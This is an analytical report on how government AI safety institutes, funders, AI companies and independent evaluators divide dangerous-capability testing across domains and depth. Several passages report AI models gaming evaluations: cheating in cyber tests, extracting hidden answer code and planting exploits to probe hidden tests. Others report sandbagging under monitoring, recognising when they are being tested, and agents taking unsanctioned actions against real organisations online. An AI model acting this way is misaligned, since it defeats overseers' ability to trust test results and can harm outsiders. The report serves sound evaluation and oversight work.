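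A capable model may score low because it ran out of tokens, refused the request, or hid what it can do. Business Standard describes Anthropic research warning that a model may refuse at first and then give the information after several follow-up questions, so a screen that asks each question once could miss the model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests without detection during a stress test in which testers pushed it to evade monitoring. However, OpenAI found no sign of the model concealing its reasoning in seemingly unrelated text.

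Above all, evaluators need to know how often the screen misses dangerous capabilities, which they can learn only by running deep tests on models that scored low. If they run deep tests only on models that scored high, they will learn about false alarms but almost nothing about misses. This problem, which medical researchers call verification bias, can make a poor diagnostic test look excellent.

Estimating a screen's miss rate reliably takes many confirmed cases. Suppose deep tests have confirmed ten dangerous capabilities in an unbiased sample of models, and the screen caught all ten. By the earlier formula for rare successes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Showing that it is below 5% would take about 60 confirmed cases with no misses, and few domains are likely to have that many. The estimate can also go out of date, because a fixed token cap limits newer models more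 than older ones.

### Random checks, lower triggers and larger screens

A programme that cannot test every domain deeply can reduce the damage from a weak screen by deeply testing a random sample of low-scoring domains, lowering the score that triggers a deep test, or spending more on the screen. The table continues the ten-domain example with invented but plausible values.

| Plan | Screen catches | False alarms | Weeks of work | Capabilities found |
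|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, then deep tests | 60% | 20% | 14.6 | 57% |
| Also deep-test a random fifth of the low scorers | 60% | 20% | 20.7 | 65% |
| Follow up at a lower score | 85% | 45% | 24.6 | 81% |
| Double the time spent on each screen | 80% | 20% | 20.4 | 76% |
| Deep tests in every domain | n/a | n/a | 40 | 95% |

In this example, a better screen is the cheapest improvement. A real programme would probably get a similar benefit in cyber, where large token budgets are cheap and reveal a lot, but improving a biology screen might mean paying for experts' time.

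With a lower trigger, the programme finds more capabilities but spends more of its budget investigating many more false alarms. A low trigger makes most sense where missing a capability would be far worse than wasting a few weeks. OpenAI in effect used one for Astra when it tightened controls because it could not rule out a Critical capability. The framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group ask for deep dives when scores suggest that a model may be nearing the Critical level.

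Random deep checks find the fewest extra capabilities per week of work. Their main value is measuring the screen's miss rate, which the other two remedies do not do. They also give every low-scoring domain some chance of a deep test. Random choices can take little effort when each test is small. In the airline study, the rule that weighed impact made one choice in ten at random and still found 82% of what an ideal tester could have found in 50 attempts. But a random deep test of a whole risk domain takes weeks.

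Learning from random checks is also slow. In the example, about one low-scoring domain in 19 has a hidden capability, so evaluators would need about 20 random checks to expect to find one. At 1.5 checks per model, that would take about 13 models. How far results from one tier can stand in for those from a higher one is a key open question, according to AISI, and at this rate a single institute could take years to answer it.

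Evaluators could speed this up by running their screens on older models that have already had deep tests. AISI periodically runs its automated and agent tests on public models to set baselines, so some of the data may already exist. The comparison would be fair only if high screen scores were not the reason evaluators tested those models deeply. Otherwise it would leave out capabilities that the screen missed.

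## How have government institutes and funders divided their effort?

AISI had about two dozen researchers when it published its first approach to evaluations in February 2024. It acknowledged that it could not test every model companies released, so it had to choose models as well as domains. It favoured the models it thought most likely to have harmful capabilities, based on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025.

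Testing more models can strain a programme's staff as much as testing more domains, because experts have to start red teaming again with each model. An institute that doubles the number of models it tests without hiring anyone halves the expert time each model gets.

### AISI's choice of domains

AISI's first agenda covered chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack, effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of models' safeguards. Two dozen people could not cover all of that alone, so AISI relied on partners. The security firm Trail of Bits broke a cyberattack into separate tasks and had its experts judge how well models did on each. Faculty AI, a British company, tested how easily users could get round safeguards. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research supplied the early demonstrations on autonomous systems.

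Partners helped AISI cover a range of risks quickly, but the early tests lacked depth. Trail of Bits' test had no comparison group of people working without a model, and Apollo's demonstration, in which a simulated trading agent acted on an insider tip, used a single invented scenario. In biology, AISI's own team ran only a screening test of 101 microbiology questions, on which accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% across models from 2021 to 2023.

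By October 2024, AISI had settled on three criteria for choosing areas. It looked for critical risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has special expertise, such as national security, and areas where it would not duplicate others' work.

These criteria fit the search-theory rule from earlier fairly well. Potential harm is part of the weight a that the rule gives each domain. Government expertise lowers τ, the difficulty of the search, because people who know the classified threat models need less time to find a capability. Other people's tests lower the chance that a dangerous capability remains undiscovered. The October list omits how likely a capability is, although AISI's February approach had required risks to be plausible. AISI also gave no numbers, so outsiders cannot check whether the domains it excluded carried less risk than the risk remaining in the ones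 it tested.

When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said that AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. AISI had tested for bias a year earlier. In one test, it asked a model to suggest careers for a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the teenager had affluent parents and 13% of the time when the parents were less well off. AISI's current list of domains doesn't cover such tests. But because the government announced the omission, readers have no reason to think that AISI has checked for bias, so the cut creates little false assurance.

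AISI's remit narrowed in subject, but its list of domains grew. Its May 2025 paper, *Our Research Agenda*, lists six: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and human influence (manipulation and persuasion). AISI said it chose them for their potential to cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It also said the list might change, and it was already considering adding AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

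### How deep AISI went in each domain

The agenda also shows how uneven the depth was.

| Domain | Tests AISI described in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | More than 80 automated tests, the hardest needing roughly an expert's skill, plus sessions in which cyber and AI specialists probed a model together |
| Autonomous systems | 50 tasks on whether a model could copy itself across the internet, covering the separate skills this would need |
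| Criminal misuse | A set of written requests for help with crime, which another model graded |
| Dual-use science | Details withheld |

The criminal misuse test was much lighter than the cyber tests. It used text only, made single requests without following up, and measured whether a model would comply rather than how much its help would benefit a criminal. AISI listed these limits and planned studies with human participants. A clean result from the 2025 version would have shown that a model refuses obvious requests, but not that it was useless to a fraudster who asked more carefully.

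AISI added the specialist sessions in cyber because it found that its quick automated tests often failed to capture the most a model could do, and so did not represent a sophisticated attacker. Two other teams work across all the domains. One studies how to measure capabilities accurately, and the other works on getting models to perform at their limit through extra training and better scaffolds. This is a sensible way to add depth, because a good elicitation method can be useful in several domains.

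AISI does not appear to publish its spending or staff numbers by domain, either in official accounts or in answers to Parliament. Its blog posts are a rough substitute. AISI published 41 between 1 January and 26 October 2026, and the table sorts them by main subject, which takes some judgement.

| Main subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Cyber capability and cyber defence | 8 |
| Loss of control, including agents that cheat, sabotage or evade monitoring | 7 |
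| Chemistry and biology | 2 |
| Human influence | 2 |
| Effects on work and how people use AI agents | 2 |
| Criminal misuse | 1 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 |
| Testing methods and tools | 5 |
| AISI's own security and its cyber-testing incident | 5 |
| Partnerships, grants and general guidance | 8 |

Of the 23 AISI blog posts about a particular kind of risk, 15 cover cyber or loss of control. This count is probably a poor guide to AISI's spending, because a post can represent a week's work or a year's. The blog also almost certainly understates AISI's work on biology. AISI can publish a cyber score without helping attackers much, but a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might be dangerous, which is presumably why AISI withheld that work from the agenda. AISI's review of 2025 reported rapid growth in biology and chemistry capabilities as well as in cyber and software,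 so it had been testing those domains regularly.

The two chemistry and biology posts, both from 26 October, also concern a different kind of system. One examines whether developers can make protein-design models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The other tests whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects less than it seems to. Both posts extend coverage to new routes within biology, but neither studies how much a chatbot would help a novice, which was the subject of the laboratory trial described earlier.

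The work on methods could affect every domain. Optstop, a tool from 2026, repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. Like the schemes for dividing runs between tasks, it should save money when evaluators want an average score. Evaluators looking for a rare success would have to set it up carefully, because ten failures in a row can look like a stable estimate of zero.

### The price of depth in cyber

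Preparing a deep test can take more effort than running it, as it did with Zero Energy, the simulated company network that two OpenAI models took over. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences.

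The models solved it the first time AISI used it. The test can still compare models by time and cost, and AISI plans to run it on other companies' systems, which would spread those five months over more models. But once every leading model succeeds every time, AISI will need a harder network to measure further improvement. In the earlier calculations, preparation that lasted for four models made it worthwhile to test all six domains. If deep cyber environments become too easy after one or two generations, the case for concentrating on fewer domains gets stronger.

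Testing in depth was worthwhile here because AISI saw the models form hypotheses and run their own experiments to get past defences, which none of its earlier networks had prompted. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. However, Help Net Security reports that AISI's five months of work did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The mistake does not seem to explain the result, but it shows that a deep test is harder to get right than a set of questions.

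Realistic tests also risk causing harm. In July 2026, AI agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber exercise took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no evidence of resulting harm. It explains that AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do, as good elicitation requires. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and acknowledged that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

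AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in August and resumed most of its work around 1 October. The pause also took effort away from other domains, since AISI says that several of its teams worked on the new security measures with help from the NCSC. Some cyber work continued, and in September AISI published results from simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least four new models during the pause, and an institute that puts most of its effort into one domain can lose more of its testing when work in that domain has to stop.

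The new controls could make future tests a little shallower. AISI used to give agents internet access by default in its cyber networks, but now requires a reason for it. Real attackers have internet access, so if AISI restricts agents too tightly, a model may fail for lack of a tool it could easily download outside the test. AISI hopes to keep the tests realistic by controlling connections one by one, but nobody yet knows how much capability the restrictions will hide. Evaluators who find no dangerous capability should report what internet access the agent had, along with its token budget.

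AISI also found in July that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Staff have to read long records of agents' actions to tell real successes from cheating. In the exercise that led to the pause, some runs had a faulty prompt, so the agent concluded no legitimate solution existed. Part of the money for depth therefore goes to checking that the tests measured what they were supposed to.

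### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early in President Trump's second term and is now called CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It tests models before release and compares them, and its remit covers cybersecurity, biological weapons and other threats, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

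The American institute has far less money than AISI. An opinion column in Mint puts its annual budget at $10 million and AISI's at about £66 million. The Associated Press gives the same American figure and calls it about an eighth of the British budget, as relayed by 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian report. The two reports agree, but they may share a source, and neither is an official set of accounts. Mint also says that AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025. This was probably an award for several years, since it is more than three and a half times the annual budget.

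The gap in testing budgets may be smaller than the gap in headline figures, because AISI's budget also covers research on safeguards and control, and CAISI can probably draw on other parts of the US government for expertise in nuclear, biological and cyber threats. Still, if a specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for only 40 people, with nothing left for computing. That is fewer than seven people for each of six domains, including the engineers. A body of that size has a strong reason to pick two or three domains or to borrow specialists.

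American policy has concentrated on cyber. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The order behind it set up a new group, and some officials complained to reporters that the group would repeat CAISI's existing work. Under Britain's criterion of avoiding duplication, the group would have tested for biology or loss of control instead, unless it could test cyber much more deeply than CAISI.

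In June, officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order, but it kept testing internally. Five months later it had still not resumed publication and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House had also asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

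Unpublished tests help the government that ordered them but don't help anyone else choose which domains to test. In the earlier three-domain example, cyber had a weight of 0.4 and biology 0.2. If another body tested cyber for two months, found nothing and published the result, cyber's remaining weight would fall to about 0.15, and an institute with a small budget should begin with biology. If the other body didn't publish, the institute would still weight cyber at 0.4 and might repeat the whole test.

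The two institutes do work together. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, weeks after the order to stop publishing, AISI released a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

### Access to American models

AISI can choose which domain to test only if the developer gives it access to the model. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026, from AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back newer models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could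 withhold new AI models* lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as the models launched at the time. Neither company confirmed the report to ITPro.

AISI's access to new models had improved by October. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not list all the models, so it remained unclear whether AISI had access to Mythos 5.1.

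An institute that loses access to a model can't test it in any domain, however carefully it has divided its budget. It also has less reason to assume that someone else is covering the gap. If only American bodies can test a model, the only government results may be unpublished.

Open-weight models offer a partial way round this, because anyone can download them and AISI can test and fine-tune them without a company's permission. In 2026, AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that lost all access to closed models could therefore still learn roughly what they could do half a year earlier, at least in cyber. That would help somewhat in planning defences, but not in deciding whether a new closed model is safe to release.

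### Europe's contracts and the international network

The European Commission has bought most of its coverage of AI risks in advance. In 2025 its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. It split the work into six contracts. Five each cover one kind of risk: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and broader social harms. The sixth is for software to run tests on AI agents.

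The first four match the systemic risks that the EU's Code of Practice singles out. Paying for each separately guarantees money for manipulation and loss of control, even if cyber produces more dramatic results. But if early tests suggested that biology was the most worrying domain, the office could not easily move the manipulation contractor's money there, because fixed contracts are hard to change.

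Divided evenly, €9 million would give each of the six contracts €1.5 million over several years. That could pay for threat models, question sets and some agent tasks, and perhaps a modest study with human participants in one domain. It would not support the depth that AISI has reached in cyber. The sixth contract should help by providing shared software, so that the other contractors won't each have to build their own. The AI Act also gives the office legal powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their models, whereas AISI depends on voluntary agreements.

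AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network could in principle let each institute specialise in one or two domains and share its results, so that even small institutes could test in depth.

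So far the members have mostly divided the work within single exercises. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The Singapore strand ran two models as agents in nine languages and used two others as judges, and people checked the judges' work. The members were more interested in learning how to test agents than in how the models scored, so the exercise improved methods but gave little assurance about any model.

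Testing in nine languages adds coverage that a single national institute would probably skip. A model that refuses to help with fraud in English may agree in another language. Governments can also share multilingual testing more easily than testing in biology or offensive cyber, where the most useful threat models are classified. The network does not seem to have published a standing division of domains among its members. Without one, a government that leaves out a domain because another institute specialises in it is assuming that the other institute will test it, and several governments could make the same assumption about the same domain.

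### What the funders pay for

Grants can fill gaps that institutes leave, and the main schemes differ in whether they buy new domains, deeper tests or better methods.

AISI's bounty programme, launched in November 2024, paid outsiders for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which can extend coverage, and for better agent scaffolds, which add depth to existing tests. A bounty suits scaffolds well, because AISI can run each entry on its own tasks and see whether scores rise. A new test is harder to judge, because someone has to decide whether the task is a valid stand-in for real harm. That requires the same scarce experts AISI would need to write the test.

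AISI's larger grants mostly pay for work other than testing. Its systemic safety scheme offered up to £200,000 a project for research on how society can withstand the effects of AI, and in April 2025 it announced 20 awards, worth at most £4 million in total. The Alignment Project, which AISI runs with other funders, had £27 million by February 2026 and chose 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended. These grants may reduce the harm from a capability that testers miss, but they do not make testers more likely to find it.

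AISI has also paid for some cheap coverage. In 2024 it funded Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about when AI might automate their own work and how evaluators could test for that. An institute can use such interviews to judge whether a neglected domain deserves a proper test, for a fraction of what the test would cost, though they do not measure what any model can do.

Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, took a broader approach in its 2025 request for proposals on capability evaluations, which sought harder tests of abilities relevant to global catastrophe, research on the science of evaluation, and better access and infrastructure for outside testers. The harder tests add depth in domains that already have tests, because older benchmarks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished strong models from one another. Research on evaluation could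 show how much existing tests miss. Better access matters because even a well-funded evaluator learns little about a closed model without it.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 through their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, with more than $10 million, partly from philanthropists. Its calls for proposals have named fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents, so it mostly pays for more work in domains that the companies already test. This could help, since outside researchers may find what a company's own team missed. But a fund that the tested companies support is less likely to look for a domain that none of them has recognised.

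All these schemes fund a project once, but a test needs continued maintenance. Tasks become too easy for newer models, graders need rechecking, and each new model needs another round of elicitation. A grant to build a test in a new domain can produce a benchmark that nobody maintains. If its tasks have leaked into training data or its token limits have become too small, its scores may still reassure people who do not know how old the test is. Funders who want to add a domain would do better to pay a small team to maintain the test for several years, even if that means supporting fewer domains.

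## How have AI companies and independent evaluators divided theirs?

Government institutes usually get a model for a few weeks before its release, while the company that built it can test it throughout development, with its own engineers and without asking permission. The domains the company chooses, and the effort it puts into each, therefore shape most of what outsiders learn about the model.

### What the companies commit to test

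Most large AI companies publish a safety framework, which lists the capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has one of them. The table compares five of these frameworks and gives the year of each. "Separate" means that the company tests the domain but reports it outside the framework. "Research" means that it studies the domain without setting danger levels.

| Domain | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic (2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (2025) | xAI (2025) |
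|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Separate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | Research | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Dropped | Separate | Yes | No | No |

In April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with one that adds loss of control. OpenAI is still rewriting its own. xAI is now called SpaceXAI.

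According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Cyber is covered in a separate section, even though Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released. A worrying cyber result can still change what the company does. For example, Anthropic widened the safety margin on Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards and accepted that they would temporarily block more harmless requests.

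The contents of a domain can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons between its two most recent risk reports, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026). "Below the threshold" may therefore mean something different in each report.

### How deep the tests went

A list of tested domains doesn't show how hard a company tested each one. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what companies had reported about elicitation. It found details for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 4.

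All three companies that gave details let the models attempt some tasks more than once. To show how much the number of attempts matters, the last column uses the earlier formula for rare successes to give the success rate per attempt that a model would need to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Test | Attempts per task | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, long virology tasks | 5 | 45% |
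| OpenAI, hacking challenges | 12 | 22% |
| Google DeepMind, cyber tests | 10 to 50 | 26% down to 6% |

A model that succeeds on one in ten attempts has only a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's virology tasks, because recent Claude models score between 0.79 and 1.00 on them. Those tasks are now too easy to distinguish one strong model from another.

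Google ran its AI research benchmarks both as 43 runs of 45 minutes and as 16 runs of two hours. Both take about 32 hours of running time, so comparing them shows whether a few long attempts reveal more than many short ones.

OpenAI's report left a more serious gap. OpenAI wrote that it used versions of GPT-5 trained to comply with requests, along with better scaffolds, "where relevant", but did not specify which tests used them. If GPT-5 scored low on a test, a reader could not tell whether it lacked the ability or had refused to help. Reported token budgets can also be wrong. Anthropic corrected its Opus 4.8 card six days after publication because it had given a limit of one million tokens for a test that had no limit.

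Biology gets the most human effort. In a July 2025 survey of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that only Anthropic had reported an uplift trial with people. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. In a later virology trial, average scores ranged from 0.27 without a model to 0.68 with Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent, according to *Section 2*, a set of published notes on that model's system card.

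Anthropic went further with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It gave 16 participants a problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another 16 a problem involving rare-earth elements. Each participant had 16 hours, so the two scenarios took 512 hours of skilled work if everyone used the full time. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results are graders' judgements, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that had no model.

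Chemistry has had much less attention than biology. Two experts did the chemical red teaming on Mythos Preview, according to the same notes. In a card that Anthropic published in February 2026, the discussions of chemical risk, radiological and nuclear risk, and biological testing all begin on the same page, and the biology results then continue for several pages. Page counts are a crude measure, but listing "chemical and biological weapons" as one entry hides this difference in treatment.

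Anthropic also relies heavily on comparing new models with its previous ones. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company ruled out the higher danger level in biology partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same weaknesses. This approach saves expert time but, like AISI's tiers, can miss slow growth in capability. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts Anthropic's biology decision for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but he wants the company to specify what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that its method will give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

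### Persuasion out, manipulation in

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three.

The company dropped persuasion from its framework on 15 April 2025. It said it would instead handle the risk through means including its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. The revised framework tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits the last condition badly, because a propaganda campaign usually takes time and its opponents can respond.

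Oren Etzioni, who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, argued that OpenAI had overlooked people who are easier to influence, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments.

Another objection is that OpenAI investigates misuse only after release, so it doesn't learn how persuasive a new model is before people start using it. It also learns only about the campaigns it happens to notice. However, OpenAI announced the change openly, so an informed reader knows that "no category reached High" no longer includes persuasion.

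Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework on 22 September 2025. It described the danger as a model that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said this built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that it would keep investing in ways to measure such manipulation. It also considered the threat fairly slow-moving and expected existing social defences to deal with much of it.

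The two companies broadly agreed that this harm develops slowly, but disagreed about whether a slow harm belongs in a framework for severe risks. Google's position seems better suited to avoiding a missed capability, since a slow harm can still be severe and measuring it early leaves time to respond. But Google's definition depends on words such as "substantially" and "severe", which can't be defined by a test score, so an outsider would find it hard to check a claim that a model is below the threshold.

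Anthropic has taken a middle course. For Opus 5.5, it tested how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. That version did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The test measures how well a model can run a campaign, which may matter as much as how convincing each message is. OpenAI could still bring persuasion back when it rewrites its Preparedness Framework, but the changes it announced in August 2026 concerned monitoring, security and earlier safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

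### Specialists and the domains they leave

Outside evaluators have mostly divided the work by domain. METR tests autonomy, meaning how well a model can carry out long tasks alone. SecureBio tests biology, Irregular tests cyber, and Apollo Research tests deception. Each specialist can spread its set-up time over several companies' models. According to a page of notes called *SecureBio*, SecureBio co-developed three kinds of test that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview: long virology tasks, questions about laboratory images and text, and tests of whether a model could design DNA fragments that evade the screening gene-synthesis companies use.

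The specialists a company invites can overlap in the risks they test. In answers published by Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) as outside assessors of its o3 model. It also gave the model to the American institute for cyber and biological tests, and to AISI for tests that included cyber and chemical risks. Cyber therefore had at least three outside testers. None of the five organisations specialises in persuasion, although AISI has a team that works on it.

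Broader evaluators cover some of what is left. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, tracks 17 indicators, including ideological bias and dark patterns (ways of steering users against their own interests), across many companies' models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments and controls their conclusions. One of its tests uses 25 scenarios, so it is closer to a screen than a deep test. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest because it rates Nvidia's models and has developed 12 safety tests with the company.

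Nobody outside government has an obvious reason to specialise in radiological and nuclear weapons, where the best threat models are classified. Chemical weapons have a similar problem and tend to get only the time biologists have left over. A specialist who published even a light test in either area would probably contribute more than a fourth evaluator would in cyber.

### What depth costs METR

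METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, uses a suite of 228 tasks, but only five would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Once a model can do most of the shorter tasks, its score depends largely on those five. A model with a true success rate of 50% on such tasks would have a 19% chance of solving at least four of the five, which would make it look much stronger than it is.

There were signs before 2026 that METR's estimates were imprecise. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit above 20 hours that it attributed to limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At 80% reliability, the model's horizon was only 27 minutes.

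Long tasks take a lot of work to add because someone has to write each one, check that it works, and establish how long it takes people. If three skilled people completed each new 16-hour task to time it, timing twenty tasks would take 960 hours, about half a year of one person's work. The faster models improve, the sooner the new tasks become too easy to measure their limits.

Cheating adds work for evaluators that running more tasks would not remove. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR reported three estimates, one for each way of scoring these attempts.

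| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The scoring rule alone changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. By comparison, AISI's twentyfold increase in token budget raised the estimated horizon of the best models about sevenfold, though on a different set of tasks. METR did not consider any of its three figures robust, but still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. Although this is METR's speciality, it based the judgement partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company it was checking.

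Some developers' models will need more of this checking than others. Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra tried to game 0.8% of tests in its scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An evaluator who reads transcripts to exclude cheating would have far more to read for the Google model and far fewer attempts left to score.

METR can afford more than most evaluators, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the American institute's reported annual budget. It plans to spend the money on work including autonomous capabilities, companies' monitoring systems, risk assessments and incident investigations. In 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get around Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. Someone from METR and someone from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, and both exercises found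 new weaknesses.

Some of this is coverage within METR's speciality, since a weak monitoring system is a different route to harm from a highly capable model. It also spreads the same experts across more projects. METR has said that it focused on capability rather than alignment when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control at the time.

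METR's work on AI research shows that a deep test can reveal how close a company may be to its own threshold. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5, it considered whether AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development, and its internal measures did not show one. Mowshowitz reports that in November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He argues that Anthropic could not then say with confidence that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. METR's figure concerned a later internal model, so it does not prove him right. But a doubling is well within METR's range, so the estimate is much less reassuring than a finding that the threshold was not reached.

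### Access sets the limit on depth

Evaluators can do little without access to the model, even if they have money and skill. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts (the model itself, information about it, and time) and defines three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
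|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the output | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also fine-tune it and see some internal data | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of its internal workings | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

Black-box (AL1) access can include a version of the model without safety training, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to switch off filters. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which included a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning, was still black-box on this scheme. Fine-tuning, the main remedy for a model that hides its abilities, begins at the grey-box level, so an evaluator with only black-box access cannot use it, however long the test lasts.

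Time is often the tighter limit. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only obvious problems, because they lack time to build new tests or rerun failed ones. For example, Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived but was concerned that the model may have recognised it was being tested, which takes more than a few days to check. Mythos 5.2 may need even more time, because Anthropic found that it suspected it was being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

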